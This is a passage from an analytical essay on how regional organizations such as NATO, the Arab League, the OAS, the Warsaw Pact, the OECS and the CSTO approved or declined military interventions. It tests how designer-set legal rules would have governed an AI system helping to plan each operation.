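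Consensus also gave the allies some control over the bombing. They divided the targets into three phases and needed the North Atlantic Council's consent to move from one phase to the next. The first covered air defences, airfields and troops, the second bridges and fuel depots, and the third sites such as police headquarters in cities. But the American and British governments raised most of the obstacles to attacking targets in the later phases, so at least some of this restraint might have existed without NATO.

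Agreement among allies is weaker evidence when they share an interest in the result. The Commission notes that the major NATO states were unwilling to accept damage to the alliance's credibility. Greece's conduct also shows that an ally could consent merely by deciding not to object. Three of the nineteen members, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, had no say in the October order because they joined NATO only on 12 March 1999.

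Russia, China and India condemned the strikes, and the Non-Aligned Movement, with 114 member states, called for an immediate end to hostilities. The ban on the use of force protects these governments too, even though they had interests of their own and not all were democracies.

The vote of 26 March is better evidence of wider support, because seven of the twelve states that voted against the Russian draft were outside NATO. IPS's *UN Rejects Russian Plea for End to Attack on Yugoslavia* (1999) mentions Malaysia and Bahrain among these seven. But a state could vote against condemning the attacks without supporting them. Slovenia and Malaysia complained that the draft ignored Yugoslavia's own violations. Argentina and Gabon also voted against it, although Franchini and Tzanakopoulos count both among the states that opposed the attacks.

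### "Illegal but legitimate"

The Commission concluded that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand. The Commission considered it justified because diplomacy had been exhausted and the campaign freed Kosovo's majority population from Serbian oppression.

Both reasons are open to challenge. The Commission finds in its own legal chapter that the negotiations relied on threats and ambiguous offers, and did not fully meet the duty to seek a peaceful settlement. That is hard to reconcile with its claim that diplomacy was exhausted. The liberation of Kosovo was an achievement, but nobody could have been sure of it on 24 March.

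The war also failed in its stated aim of preventing mass expulsions. The Commission estimated that about 1,000 civilians died between February and September 1998. It estimated that around 10,000 people were killed from 24 March to 19 June 1999, most of them by Yugoslav forces, and that about 863,000 civilians left Kosovo or were driven out. It found that the bombing created conditions that made these attacks feasible but did not provoke them. It also documented about 500 civilian deaths from the NATO campaign.

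Lawyers who agree that the campaign was illegal disagree about how serious the breach was. Simma thought that "only a thin red line" separated the campaign from legality, because the allies had tried to stay close to the Council's resolutions. Cassese, in *Ex iniuria ius oritur*, replied that the breach was not negligible and that calling the case exceptional did not excuse it. Under either view, an AI system bound by international law would have to treat the campaign as illegal.

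### Judging a state that had no seat

Yugoslavia had no representative in the NATO body that decided to bomb it, whereas Burundi had spoken at the African Union meeting that authorized a force for its territory. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights complained in April 1999 that NATO was "the sole judge" of what it could bomb. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice that month, but the court found it lacked jurisdiction and never ruled on the war's legality.

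The stronger version of the complaint is that nobody outside the alliance, with less at stake, checked NATO's judgment. A regional organization that acts against an outsider is a party to the dispute, however many members it has. The complaint cannot mean that a target state should have a veto, because no government would approve an attack on itself. NATO decides by consensus, so a member could veto an attack on itself, and the rule therefore protects members far better than it protects their neighbours.

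In *Anticipatory Humanitarian Intervention in Kosovo* (1999), Jonathan Charney hoped the case might lead to a new rule letting regional organizations stop mass atrocities without the Security Council's approval, with limits on abuse. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos reject this idea, arguing that if an organization can decide for itself that the conditions for war are met, its members regain an unregulated right to use force. Their objection is convincing unless the rule includes an outside check, which would bring back the risk of deadlock.

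The legal scholar Vaughan Lowe warned at the time that other states would also claim to be special cases. On 18 March 2014 President Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo to defend Russia's annexation of Crimea. He relied mainly on Kosovo's later secession from Serbia, which many Western governments had recognized, so the parallel with the bombing is looser than critics of NATO sometimes suggest. Despite Putin's comparison, the General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, against recognizing any change in Crimea's status.

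### How an AI system would have acted

If a NATO member's air force had used an AI system to plan the strikes, a permission rule would have let the system help from 13 October 1998, when NATO issued its activation order. The system would then have had to decide whether that order still covered an attack five months later, after a deal and a new round of talks. Once the campaign started, it would have needed the Council's consent to each new phase.

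Under a condition rule that required Security Council authorization or Yugoslavia's consent in addition to NATO's approval, the AI system would have refused to help with the bombing. It could have helped the international force deploy from 10 June, when the force had both authorization and consent. It could also have helped with the 2011 operation in Libya, which NATO commanded and the Security Council had authorized. A designer could let a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly substitute for authorization or consent, although such a vote is only a recommendation. In 1999, the allies would then have had to seek support outside NATO, and they would probably have failed to get enough.

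That refusal might have left Kosovo's Albanians under Serbian rule. It is uncertain whether more of them would have died, because most of the killings and expulsions came after the bombing began. But anyone who accepts the Commission's verdict has to count the refusal as a serious drawback of the condition rule.

Under an evidence rule based only on legality, the system would also have refused on 24 March. The Council's resolutions showed how grave the crisis was, but none authorized force, and the allies could not agree on another legal ground. The vote of 26 March came too late to affect that decision.

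If the designer had let the system weigh legitimacy as well, its answer would have depended heavily on its forecast of what the bombing would achieve. NATO expected a short campaign to make Milošević sign the Rambouillet agreement, but the bombing lasted 78 days. The alliance also underestimated the risk that his forces would turn on Kosovo's Albanians. A system that relied on NATO's forecasts would probably have agreed to help.

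## The Arab League on Libya in 2011 and Yemen in 2015

In 2011, twelve years after Kosovo, NATO fought an air war in Libya, this time with the UN Security Council's authorization. The Arab League had asked the Council for a no-fly zone five days before the vote. The African Union, to which Libya also belonged, had rejected any foreign military intervention. In Yemen in 2015, the League approved a bombing campaign by several of its members after it had begun.

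### How the League decides

The League has 22 members, each with one vote in its Council. The Council meets at the level of foreign ministers or, at summits, heads of state. Its founding treaty, the 1945 Pact of the League of Arab States, gives the Council little power over the use of force. Under Article VI, if a state attacks or threatens a member, that member can call a Council meeting, and the Council must decide unanimously how to repel the aggression. If the aggressor is a member, its vote does not count.

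The Arab League's Pact has no equivalent to the African Union's power to intervene over atrocities or ECOWAS's power to intervene over coups. Article VIII even commits members to respect each other's systems of government and to avoid any action meant to change them.

Article VII makes unanimous decisions binding on every member, but majority decisions bind only the states that accept them. The League also has no way to make a member comply, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Arab League* notes. The limits on an AI system tied to the League would therefore depend on which government it worked for. The same majority resolution could bind Qatar's system but not Algeria's.

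Arab leaders agreed in 2005 to loosen these rules. Mahmassani (2005) sent their amendments to the UN in *Letter dated 18 April 2005 from the Permanent Observer of the League*. Under the amendments, two-thirds of the members present and voting could decide on measures against aggression if the members could not agree unanimously. Other important decisions would also need a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The amendments would take effect once a majority of members had ratified them.

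A year later, another summit listed peace and security among the subjects that need a two-thirds vote. But its resolution still described Article VI as requiring unanimity (transmitted to the UN in Mahmassani, 2006, *Letter dated 27 April 2006 from the Permanent Observer of the League*). The leaders apparently did not think their amendment to that article was in force yet.

It is unclear which voting rule applied in 2011. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the League as deciding by majority, while The Global Observatory's *Arab Spring Revives Role of the Arab League* (2011) says that decisions on aggression against a member still required unanimity.

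### Libya: two organizations, two answers

In February 2011, protests against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, turned into an armed uprising, and his forces attacked it with aircraft and heavy weapons. The League suspended Libya from its meetings. On 2 March its foreign ministers considered coordinating a no-fly zone with the African Union, according to SAnews' *Arab League calls on Libya to halt violence* (2011). The two organizations then took opposing positions.

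The African Union's Peace and Security Council met at heads-of-state level on 10 March, and Libya's representative addressed the meeting. In its communiqué, the African Union (2011) condemned the indiscriminate use of force "whoever it comes from" and rejected "any foreign military intervention, whatever its form". It set up a committee of five heads of state to mediate.

The League's foreign ministers met in Cairo two days later. MEED's *Regional body asks UN impose restrictions* reports that they refused to admit a delegation Gaddafi had sent. Mahmassani's *Letter dated 14 March 2011 from the Permanent Observer of the League* (2011) gives the text of their decision, Resolution 7360. The resolution calls on the Security Council to impose a no-fly zone on Libyan military aircraft at once and to create safe havens in areas under bombardment. It also declares that the Libyan authorities have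 "forfeited all legitimacy".

The same resolution rejects "all forms of foreign intervention in Libya", which is hard to reconcile with its request for foreign aircraft to enforce a no-fly zone. The ministers may have meant that the zone would prevent something worse, because they also warned that a failure to act would lead to foreign intervention. The wording probably helped reluctant governments support the resolution.

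News reports differ on who objected. PBS NewsHour's *Arab League Backs No-Fly Zone in Libya* (2011) says that every member except Syria and Algeria supported the request. Ahram Online's *Arab majority favour Libyan no-fly zone, but no resolution*, citing people in the meeting, says that those two governments feared foreign intervention and perhaps occupation, as in Iraq, while the six Gulf monarchies wanted a no-fly zone immediately. RIA Novosti's *Arab League votes for no-fly zone over Libya* (2011) contradicts earlier accounts, reporting that all members voted in favour. Syria and Algeria may have argued against the request and then voted for it.

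The official text records neither the vote nor the attendance, so an AI system could not have told from it whether the decision bound Algeria or whether enough members had been present.

The press also overstated part of the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Arab League backs no-fly zone in Libya* (2011) reported, citing Egyptian state television, that the League would formally recognize the rebel council in Benghazi as the Libyan people's representative. In Resolution 7360, the League promised only to "cooperate and liaise" with the council. A system that took consent from whichever government the League recognized could have accepted an invitation from the rebels because of a news report.

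### From request to authorization

The League could not impose a no-fly zone itself, but its request made it easier for other governments to justify one. The Daily Beast reported that NATO had named regional support as a precondition for acting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Arab League now worried about Qaddafi retaliation after supporting Libya no-fly zone* judged that the Security Council would probably not have passed Resolution 1973 without the League's endorsement. AFRICOM's *U.N. Security Council Approves No-Fly Zone over Libya* quotes Susan Rice, the US ambassador, calling the resolution "a powerful response to that call". China, which could have vetoed the resolution, told the Council that it attached great importance to the positions of the League and the African Union.

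The vote on 17 March was ten in favour and none against, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011). The resolution needed nine votes, so any two of its three African supporters, Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa, could have defeated it by abstaining. South Africa also sat on the African Union's mediation committee. African governments were less united against intervention than the communiqué of 10 March suggested.

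The preamble of UN Security Council Resolution 1973 takes note of both regional decisions, but it mentions the African Union's communiqué only for having established the committee. An AI system that read only the resolution would not have learned that the African Union opposed intervention.

The Council also went further than the League had asked. It banned all flights over Libya, not just military ones, and let states use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and civilian areas, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. According to the United Nations' *UN Resolution 1973*, Russia complained that nobody had explained who would enforce these measures, how, or within what limits.

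### Did the campaign exceed its mandate?

American, British and French forces struck Libya's air defences on 19 March. The next day Amr Moussa, the League's secretary-general, objected: "We want to protect civilians, not the bombing of more civilians" (Egypt Independent, *Amr Moussa criticizes allied bombing of Libya*). On 21 March, standing beside Ban Ki-moon, he said the League had no objection to the Council's decision (Reuters, *Arab League Secretary-General Amr Moussa says he respects the UN-sanctioned strikes*, 2011). He later told Dergham that he had spoken out because of reports of civilian casualties (*The goal in Libya is not regime change*).

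Moussa had some warning that a no-fly zone might require strikes on Libyan air bases. The Obama administration had said so publicly, and the Los Angeles Times repeated it in its report on the League's decision. His criticism also had no legal effect on the request, because the ministers had adopted Resolution 7360 and did not withdraw it. An AI system therefore should not have stopped work because of a press statement by the secretary-general, but it could reasonably have treated the statement as a reason to check for civilian casualties.

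NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March. Germany, which had abstained in the Security Council vote, kept its forces out of the fighting but did not use NATO's consensus procedure to block the operation. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan sent aircraft. The campaign continued until 31 October, eleven days after rebels killed Gaddafi.

Supporters of the campaign argue that its mandate was broad. The resolution covered civilians "under threat of attack", which need not mean an attack in progress. Gaddafi's army besieged the city of Misrata for weeks, and it might have attacked other towns as soon as NATO's aircraft left. On this view, its command posts and supply lines were legitimate targets wherever they were.

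Critics answer that NATO ended up fighting for one side. It bombed government forces while rebels advanced, including around Sirte, Gaddafi's home town, where civilians had reason to fear the rebels. France also airdropped weapons to the rebels. In April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations as long as he was in power. In 2016 the British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change.

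The critics have the better argument about the last months of the campaign. The early strikes stopped an army that was approaching Benghazi, a city the resolution names. By the autumn, NATO had to treat the government's survival as the threat in order to claim that it was only protecting civilians. On that reading, the authorization would hardly ever run out while Gaddafi held on.

Meanwhile, the African Union kept trying to mediate. Its committee could not fly into Libya after the UN Security Council's vote. When it arrived in April, Gaddafi accepted its plan, but the rebels rejected it because he would have stayed in power. The African Union's *Full communiqué of the 291st Meeting of the Peace and Security Council* shows that it still backed a political solution in August, when the rebels were already in Tripoli. In October, Russia cited Libya when it vetoed a draft resolution on Syria.

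### Yemen: the strikes come first

The Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen, seized the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014. They put President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi under house arrest in January 2015, and he resigned. In February he escaped to the southern port of Aden and withdrew his resignation.

What followed took three weeks:

- **24 March.** Hadi told the Security Council that he had asked the Gulf states and the League for immediate support, "including military intervention". He cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, the League's Pact and an Arab defence treaty.
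- **26 March.** A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began air strikes. Hadi had fled Aden as the Houthis approached, and he reached Riyadh the same day.
- **28–29 March.** The League's summit, at Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, endorsed the campaign. Iraq objected.
- **14 April.** The Security Council adopted Resolution 2216 by fourteen votes to none, with Russia abstaining.

Resolution 2216 imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis and their allies, demanded that they withdraw from the areas they had seized, and reaffirmed Hadi's legitimacy. The Council acted under Chapter VII and noted his request for help, but it neither authorized nor condemned the coalition's strikes. An AI system that searched the text for "Chapter VII" and "military intervention" would have found both and could have wrongly concluded that the Council had authorized the strikes.

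The war's legality therefore depended mainly on Hadi's invitation. Self-defence is a weaker basis because it requires an armed attack by an outside state, or something close to one. The Gulf governments accused Iran of backing the Houthis, but under the Nicaragua ruling, arming them would not have met that requirement.

### Could Hadi still invite foreign troops?

The first argument against Hadi's authority is that he had resigned. His two-year transitional term, which he won in 2012 in an election with no other candidate, had also been extended by a year, and that extension had run out by the time he asked for help. He no longer held the capital, and he left Aden just before the strikes began. Some lawyers add that no government may invite foreign troops into a civil war, because the people of the country should settle who governs them.

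Hadi's request can be defended on each of these points. He had submitted his resignation under duress, and parliament never accepted it. Under the transitional agreement, he was to stay in office until voters elected a successor, and the Houthis had disrupted that process. On 22 March, two days before the request, the Security Council had issued a statement supporting his legitimacy, and no other state recognized the Houthis as Yemen's government. In practice, many governments have also accepted foreign help against rebels, despite theoretical objections to intervention in civil wars.

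Hadi's claim resembles that of Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, whom most states still recognized as president of Sierra Leone after the 1997 coup. It was stronger than Adama Barrow's in The Gambia in that Hadi had already governed, but weaker in that Barrow had just won a contested election. On balance, Hadi's invitation was probably valid in March 2015.

The justification based on Hadi's consent became less convincing as the war went on. He spent most of the following years in Riyadh as a guest of Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen with his permission, so he could hardly have told it to stop. He handed over power there in April 2022. An AI system that checked his consent only on the first day would have treated a letter written while he was in Aden as permission for seven years of war.

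### Asking first, and approving afterwards

The League asked for force in Libya, and the Security Council decided whether to allow it. Most of the Council's members were from outside the Arab world, and any permanent member could have blocked the request. A few League members later took part in the bombing, but they could not authorize it themselves.

Nothing comparable happened over Yemen. Nine League members had joined the coalition: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Sudan. When the summit met, these governments were voting on a war they were already fighting in Yemen, which was itself taking part in the summit. A refusal would have embarrassed them but come too late to prevent the intervention.

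In 2011 the League had also approved an intervention after it began. On 22 March it confirmed the "legitimacy" of sending Gulf troops into Bahrain, where they had arrived the week before to support the monarchy against protesters. Inter Press Service's *Two-Faced Arab League Losing Ground* (2011) quotes the Egyptian analyst Abdelhalim Kandil, who thought that Gulf money gave Saudi Arabia disproportionate influence over the League. Kandil was a critic of the League, but its decisions on Bahrain and Yemen fit his account.

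The Pact suggests a remedy, since Article V bars states from the Council's deliberations on certain disputes between them and Article VI excludes an aggressor's vote. A designer could apply the same principle by having an AI system disregard the votes of states taking part in the operation. The League's endorsement of the Yemen war would then have rested on at most a dozen governments, and the system would have needed a published vote to count them.

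### When two regional organizations disagree

An instruction telling an AI system to follow "the target's regional organization" would have been ambiguous for Libya, which belonged to both the African Union and the Arab League.

The African Union had a stronger procedural claim to be heard than the Arab League. Presidents made its decision, while foreign ministers made the League's. It also heard from Libya's representative, whom the League excluded, and Libya had accepted its right to intervene against grave crimes, a power the League lacked. But neither organization was impartial, since Gaddafi had been one of the African Union's main funders and several Gulf rulers in the League were on bad terms with him.

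A system could follow whichever organization approves, but a government that wants war would then seek approval from the one more likely to give it. In 2011, the Western powers emphasized the League's request and gave little weight to the African Union's objection. If a refusal always prevailed instead, either organization could block an operation that the Security Council had authorized, which is more power than the Charter gives a regional body.

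The most defensible rule is to name the relevant organizations in advance and treat disagreement between them as no regional approval, unless the Security Council authorizes the operation. This rule would have stopped a NATO state's system from helping on 12 March 2011 and allowed it to help on 17 March, when the Council authorized force. It would have made no difference in Yemen, because no second regional organization both had a claim to decide and held a different view.

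### The rules applied to both wars

Under a permission rule, whether an AI system helped in Libya would have depended on which organization it was tied to. A system tied to the African Union would have refused throughout. One tied to the League should also have refused at first, because the League had asked the Council to act but had not approved any attack. Headlines announcing that the League "backs" a no-fly zone could easily have misled it. A system tied to NATO would have joined a war that its French and British users had been fighting since 19 March and helped until the end of October.

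In Yemen, a system that followed the League would have refused to help on 26 March and helped from 29 March. A three-day delay is a very small restraint on a war this deadly. The UN Development Programme estimates that 377,000 people had died by the end of 2021, most of them from indirect causes such as hunger and disease.

A condition rule works well for the start of the Libyan campaign. After the League's request, the system would have waited for the Council's authorization and then helped protect Benghazi. The rule is harder to apply to later targets. In October a NATO aircraft hit the convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing Sirte, and NATO said that the armed vehicles had threatened civilians. The system would have had only minutes to accept that explanation or judge it for itself, with little information beyond what the air force gave it.

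For Yemen, the second condition is Hadi's consent. A system that required the consenting government to have effective control would have refused to help. One that relied on outside recognition would have helped as soon as the summit endorsed the strikes, and so would have assisted in almost the whole war, even though the same test gave a sensible answer in The Gambia. A designer could limit that assistance by making consent expire after a few months and accepting a renewal only from a government back in its own country.

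Under an evidence rule, the Council's authorization would have outweighed the African Union's objection to the Libyan campaign, though the system might have urged its users to let the mediators in first. On Yemen, it could have acted sooner than under the other rules, because Hadi's written request and the Council's statement of 22 March were available before the first strike. The League's endorsement added little to them. The strongest case was for stopping the advance on Aden, the emergency Hadi had described. A cautious system might have helped with that and asked for new evidence before planning strikes on Sanaa.

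## When blocs approved attacks by their own members

Nine of the Arab League governments that approved the war in Yemen were already fighting it. In three Cold War interventions, one great power supplied most of the troops, and the governments that supported it were its allies or relied on it for protection.

### Dominican Republic, 1965: a vote after the landing

On 24 April 1965 a group of officers overthrew the Dominican Republic's unelected government to bring back Juan Bosch, the elected president whom the military had removed in 1963. Most of the armed forces opposed them, and fighting broke out in the capital, Santo Domingo. On 28 April a newly formed military junta asked the United States to intervene, and 400 marines landed that day.

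The junta's request is weak evidence of consent, because the junta did not control the country and the US embassy had influenced the wording. According to Larman Wilson's *La intervención de los Estados Unidos de America en el Caribe*, the junta first asked for help against a communist takeover, but the US ambassador told it to say instead that it could not protect American lives.

The United States initially justified the landing as a rescue of its citizens. *The Dominican Crisis* (Naughton, 1965) accepts this justification but argues that the troops needed another legal basis to stay once the evacuation was over. By 2 May President Lyndon Johnson was warning of a communist dictatorship. The OAS charter prohibited intervention for any reason and even temporary military occupation. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, dismissed strict readings of such rules as "fundamentalist".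 The law professor Wolfgang Friedmann replied that Meeker was arguing about policy, not law.

The OAS Council had met on the morning of the landing and taken no action. On 6 May the members' foreign ministers voted to create an Inter-American force that would absorb the American troops. A note to the OAS's *Organization of American States Resolution Establishing the Inter-American Armed Force* (1965) lists fourteen votes in favour, including those of the United States and the Dominican Republic. Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay voted against, and Venezuela abstained. TIME's *The Hemisphere* reported that this was barely enough for the required two-thirds majority. The resolution needed all fourteen votes, so losing either the American or the Dominican vote would have defeated it.

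The Dominican vote was dubious. The deposed government had appointed the delegate, José Bonilla Atiles, who represented only one side of the civil war (Harvey 2020, *Revisitando el punto de inflexión interamericano en la Guerra Fría*). According to Wilson, Bonilla later claimed to represent the junta and then its successor. After the vote, Mexico challenged his credentials. The credentials committee recommended declaring his seat vacant, but most member states wanted to keep him, and the committee resigned in protest.

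In *The Dominican Republic* (Fenwick, 1966), Charles Fenwick supports the American landing but has trouble with this resolution. He defends the landing as self-defence, citing Cuba as proof of what a communist government would do. He thinks the OAS could have sent a force to stop a communist takeover, because its members had declared in 1954 that communist control of an American state would threaten peace. But there was no two-thirds majority for stating that purpose, so the resolution spoke of restoring "normal conditions", which Fenwick finds much harder to justify. In the resolution's defence, the force helped to keep the two sides apart until elections in 1966.

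Five members voted against the resolution, so the United States did not control the whole OAS. It needed the votes of two-thirds of the members, so it lobbied governments across the hemisphere and offered to fly in their troops. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told colleagues that the purpose was "giving an international cover to American military involvement". A Brazilian general took command, but his American deputy had instructions to follow Washington if its aims differed from those of the OAS. UN Peacekeeping reports that by 26 June the force had 12,400 American and 1,700 Latin American troops. According to the United Nations record of a Security Council meeting, the United States announced that its soldiers had put on OAS armbands.

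### Czechoslovakia, 1968: five allies invade a sixth

In 1968 Alexander Dubček, Czechoslovakia's communist leader, relaxed censorship and began political reforms. On the night of 20 August about 250,000 troops from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, invaded his country. *The photo from the Prague Spring* (Hamara, 2018) names the five invading states as the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria and East Germany, although most East German forces stayed behind. Romania refused to take part. The invasion killed about 100 Czechoslovak citizens, according to ENRS's *Warsaw Pact Invasion of Czechoslovakia*.

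Harlan Cleveland, the American official who worried about the legal defence of the Cuban quarantine, had warned of almost exactly this in 1962.

The Soviet Union claimed that Czechoslovak leaders had asked for help. A few hardliners had written to Moscow, in a letter that became public only in 1992, but they had no authority to speak for the state. The country's legitimate authorities condemned the invasion. According to the United Nations record, an opponent in the Security Council debate called the Soviet claim "an inept and obvious fraud". An AI system that checked only the signatures on the letter would have found that they belonged to real and fairly senior officials.

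Supporters of the invasion also argued that socialist states had a duty to defend socialism in one another's countries, an idea later known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. *The Intervention in Czechoslovakia* describes it as a kind of regional socialist international law. Soviet leaders feared that a reformed Czechoslovakia would leave the alliance and expose its border with West Germany. But the Warsaw Treaty provided for collective defence only against an armed attack, and none had happened. It also committed its members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. In any case, a regional doctrine could not override the UN Charter.

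The Warsaw Pact's highest political body is not known to have approved the invasion. The five governments had coordinated their position at meetings without Romania, so they had an agreement among some of the alliance's members, although it looked like a decision by the alliance.

Soviet power explains much of this agreement. The Soviet Union had troops in Poland, Hungary and East Germany, and had installed Hungary's leader after crushing an uprising there in 1956. But the Polish and East German leaders also feared that reform would spread to their own countries, and pressed Moscow to act. Romania may have found it easier to refuse because it no longer had Soviet troops on its territory, but Bulgaria had none either and joined the invasion.

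The Security Council voted ten to two to condemn the invasion, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution, according to *This Day In History*. Hungary, one of the invaders, cast the other vote against. Czechoslovakia's delegation had told the Council that the invasion was illegal. Days later, after Soviet leaders had taken Dubček to Moscow and pressed him into an agreement, Czechoslovakia asked the Council to drop the matter. In October it signed a treaty allowing Soviet troops to stay. An AI system that followed the latest statement from a recognized government would have counted the treaty as consent, even though the government signed it under occupation.

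### Grenada, 1983: an invitation from the neighbours

On 19 October 1983 soldiers in Grenada killed Maurice Bishop, the prime minister, during a power struggle inside his Marxist government. A military council took over and imposed a 96-hour curfew. Two days later, members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), a group of seven small island states that included Grenada, decided to intervene and seek outside help. American troops landed on 25 October, followed by about 300 soldiers and police from Caribbean countries.

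*The Grenada Intervention* gives three grounds for President Ronald Reagan's decision to intervene: an appeal from Grenada's Governor-General, a request from the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), and danger to about 1,000 Americans on the island. In a statement circulated by the United Nations, the OECS relied on Article 8 of its treaty and said that Grenada's military build-up threatened neighbouring countries.

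Article 8 concerns collective defence against external aggression, and Grenada had not attacked anyone. The voting rule in Article 6 was another obstacle. It requires every member present and voting to agree, and a decision takes effect only after absent members have ratified it or given notice that they abstain. Grenada Parliament's *Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States Act* (2021) includes the treaty as a schedule, so Grenada had accepted this rule. Grenada was absent and neither ratified the decision nor gave notice that it abstained.

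Supporters answered that Grenada had no legitimate government left to ratify anything. This was reasonable on the facts, but the treaty made no exception for a member without a legitimate government. The argument also made the operation depend on the Governor-General, Sir Paul Scoon, who represented the Queen and was arguably the only remaining lawful authority.

Scoon's letter asking for help is dated 24 October, the day before the landing, but became public only after the troops had arrived. Critics suspected he signed it after the landing. In a BBC interview on 31 October, Scoon said he had asked for outside help, but not for an invasion. It was also unclear whether his office allowed him to invite foreign troops without ministers to advise him. If he did make an earlier private request, the operation had a better legal basis than all but a few people could have known at the time.

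The United States was not a member of the OECS and had no vote. Some island leaders, above all Eugenia Charles of Dominica, wanted the intervention for their own reasons, but their countries had almost no armed forces and could not have acted alone. American ships had turned towards Grenada before the OECS met. According to press reports, officials in Washington had drafted the written request.

Few other governments accepted the American case. On 28 October, eleven members of the Security Council voted for a resolution deploring the intervention, but the United States vetoed it. On 2 November the General Assembly passed a similar resolution by 108 votes to 9, with 27 abstentions. Seven of the nine opposing states had taken part in the operation. *United States Action in Grenada*, a report by American lawyers, concedes that a "strained if marginally plausible" case could be made for the operation's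 legality, but doubts that it would convince anyone else. The intervention was popular in Grenada, however, and elections followed in 1984.

### Kazakhstan, 2022: the government asked

The Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led alliance of former Soviet republics, sent troops to Kazakhstan in January 2022. Protests over fuel prices had turned violent, and on 5 January President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev publicly asked the CSTO for help. Its chair, Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan of Armenia, announced within hours that it would send peacekeepers. About 2,500 troops, mostly Russian, guarded airports and other important sites, and all had left by 19 January.

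The CSTO relied on its treaty's provision on aggression. Tokayev blamed foreign-trained terrorists, but his government never published convincing evidence of an attack from abroad. A recognized president who still controlled most of the state had asked for help, and that was enough to justify the operation without such an attack. Russia dominated the force, as the United States had in Santo Domingo, but Kazakhstan made its request publicly and before the troops arrived.

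A government can lawfully invite foreign help and then use it to repress its own people. Kazakh forces killed many protesters, and Tokayev ordered them to fire without warning. Foreign soldiers guarded airports, which freed Kazakh units for other work, so an AI system that helped a CSTO member plan the mission would have contributed indirectly to the crackdown.

### When organizations held back

Alliances also sometimes decline to support their strongest members. The United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq in March 2003 without NATO's approval. The United States never asked the North Atlantic Council to approve the invasion, and the Council had already split over Turkey's defence. NATO therefore never formally rejected the war, but approval required consensus, which was practically unattainable.

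In June 1979, with Nicaragua's dictator close to defeat, the United States proposed that the OAS send a peace force. The other members refused, before any operation had begun. They had voted for a force in 1965, when American troops were already in Santo Domingo. This suggests that governments are more likely to approve an intervention that is already under way, though Latin American politics had also changed a great deal by 1979.

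The CSTO has turned down requests too. In 2010 Kyrgyzstan's interim government asked Russia for troops during ethnic violence in the south of the country. Russia called it an internal matter, and the CSTO sent equipment but no troops. Russia had little wish to intervene, so the refusal doesn't show that the other members could have restrained it.

### Signs that a bloc is serving its strongest state

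Some signs that a powerful state has captured a regional decision are visible from outside:

| Case | Force before approval? | Role of the state that sent most troops | Problem with the decision | Target's voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | Yes, by eight days | Voted in favour | Depended on a disputed delegate | One side in the civil war |
| Czechoslovakia | No known approval | Led the group | No known decision by the top body | None |
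| Grenada | No, but ships were on their way | Outside the OECS, but vital to its plan | Absent member did not ratify | None |
| Kazakhstan | No | Took part in the decision | Doubtful claim of aggression | Asked for help |

None of these signs is proof by itself. Nigeria probably bombed the mutineers in Benin before ECOWAS had approved anything, but Benin's government had asked it to. The strongest member leads most regional operations because it has the aircraft and soldiers. An AI system that checked only whether the target had a delegate would have accepted Bonilla, so it would also have to check whom the delegate represented.

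The table leaves out when each invitation became public, which may be a more useful sign. In the Dominican Republic, Czechoslovakia and Grenada, the intervening states all relied on an invitation from someone whose authority was in doubt. Two of the three letters became public only after troops had arrived, and the US embassy had helped word the third. An AI system could require that an invitation be public, or at least have reached a body outside the intervening states, before troops move. This might delay help to a government under attack, but Tokayev asked for help publicly during a crisis.

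These cases are hand-picked, so they can show that capture happens and what it looks like, but not how often it happens. The invasions of Czechoslovakia and Grenada are famous partly because so many governments condemned them, while operations that everyone accepted get less study. Refusals are even harder to count, because a government that expects to lose a vote may never ask for one.

A systematic dataset would help researchers estimate how often a regional organization's approval is trustworthy. The International Military Intervention dataset, compiled by political scientists, covers more than a thousand cases of troops crossing borders since 1946, but it was not designed to record whether a regional organization voted first, who was absent or how much the voters depended on the intervening state. Researchers would have to add this information and include requests that organizations refused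 or that governments withdrew.

### What the three rules would have allowed

Suppose the leading state in each case had used an AI system to plan its operation.

Under a permission rule, the system would have refused to plan the Dominican landing on 28 April 1965 but agreed to help from 6 May, when thousands of American troops were already ashore. For Czechoslovakia, it would have refused if it required a formal Warsaw Pact decision, but might have helped if it accepted a joint statement by most members. For Grenada, a system tied to the OECS would have helped from 21 October unless it checked the rule on absent members. One tied to the OAS, to which both Grenada and the United States belonged, would have refused because the OAS never approved the operation. The system would have helped in Kazakhstan and refused in Iraq.

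A condition rule that also required Security Council authorization or valid consent would have done better. It would have blocked the occupation of Santo Domingo even after the OAS vote, because neither the junta nor Bonilla could speak for the whole country. It would have blocked the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the later occupation too, provided that it excluded consent given under military pressure. In Grenada, the result would have depended on Scoon's consent. A system with access only to public documents would have refused to help on 25 October, while one that accepted a private message relayed by the US government might have helped. The rule would have permitted the Kazakh mission and blocked the Iraq war.

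The condition rule would also have stopped the system from helping to evacuate foreigners from Santo Domingo in the first days. A designer could exempt short rescue missions, with a limit on troop numbers and a withdrawal date. The exemption would need strict enforcement, since the Dominican operation began with 400 marines and grew to about 23,000 troops.

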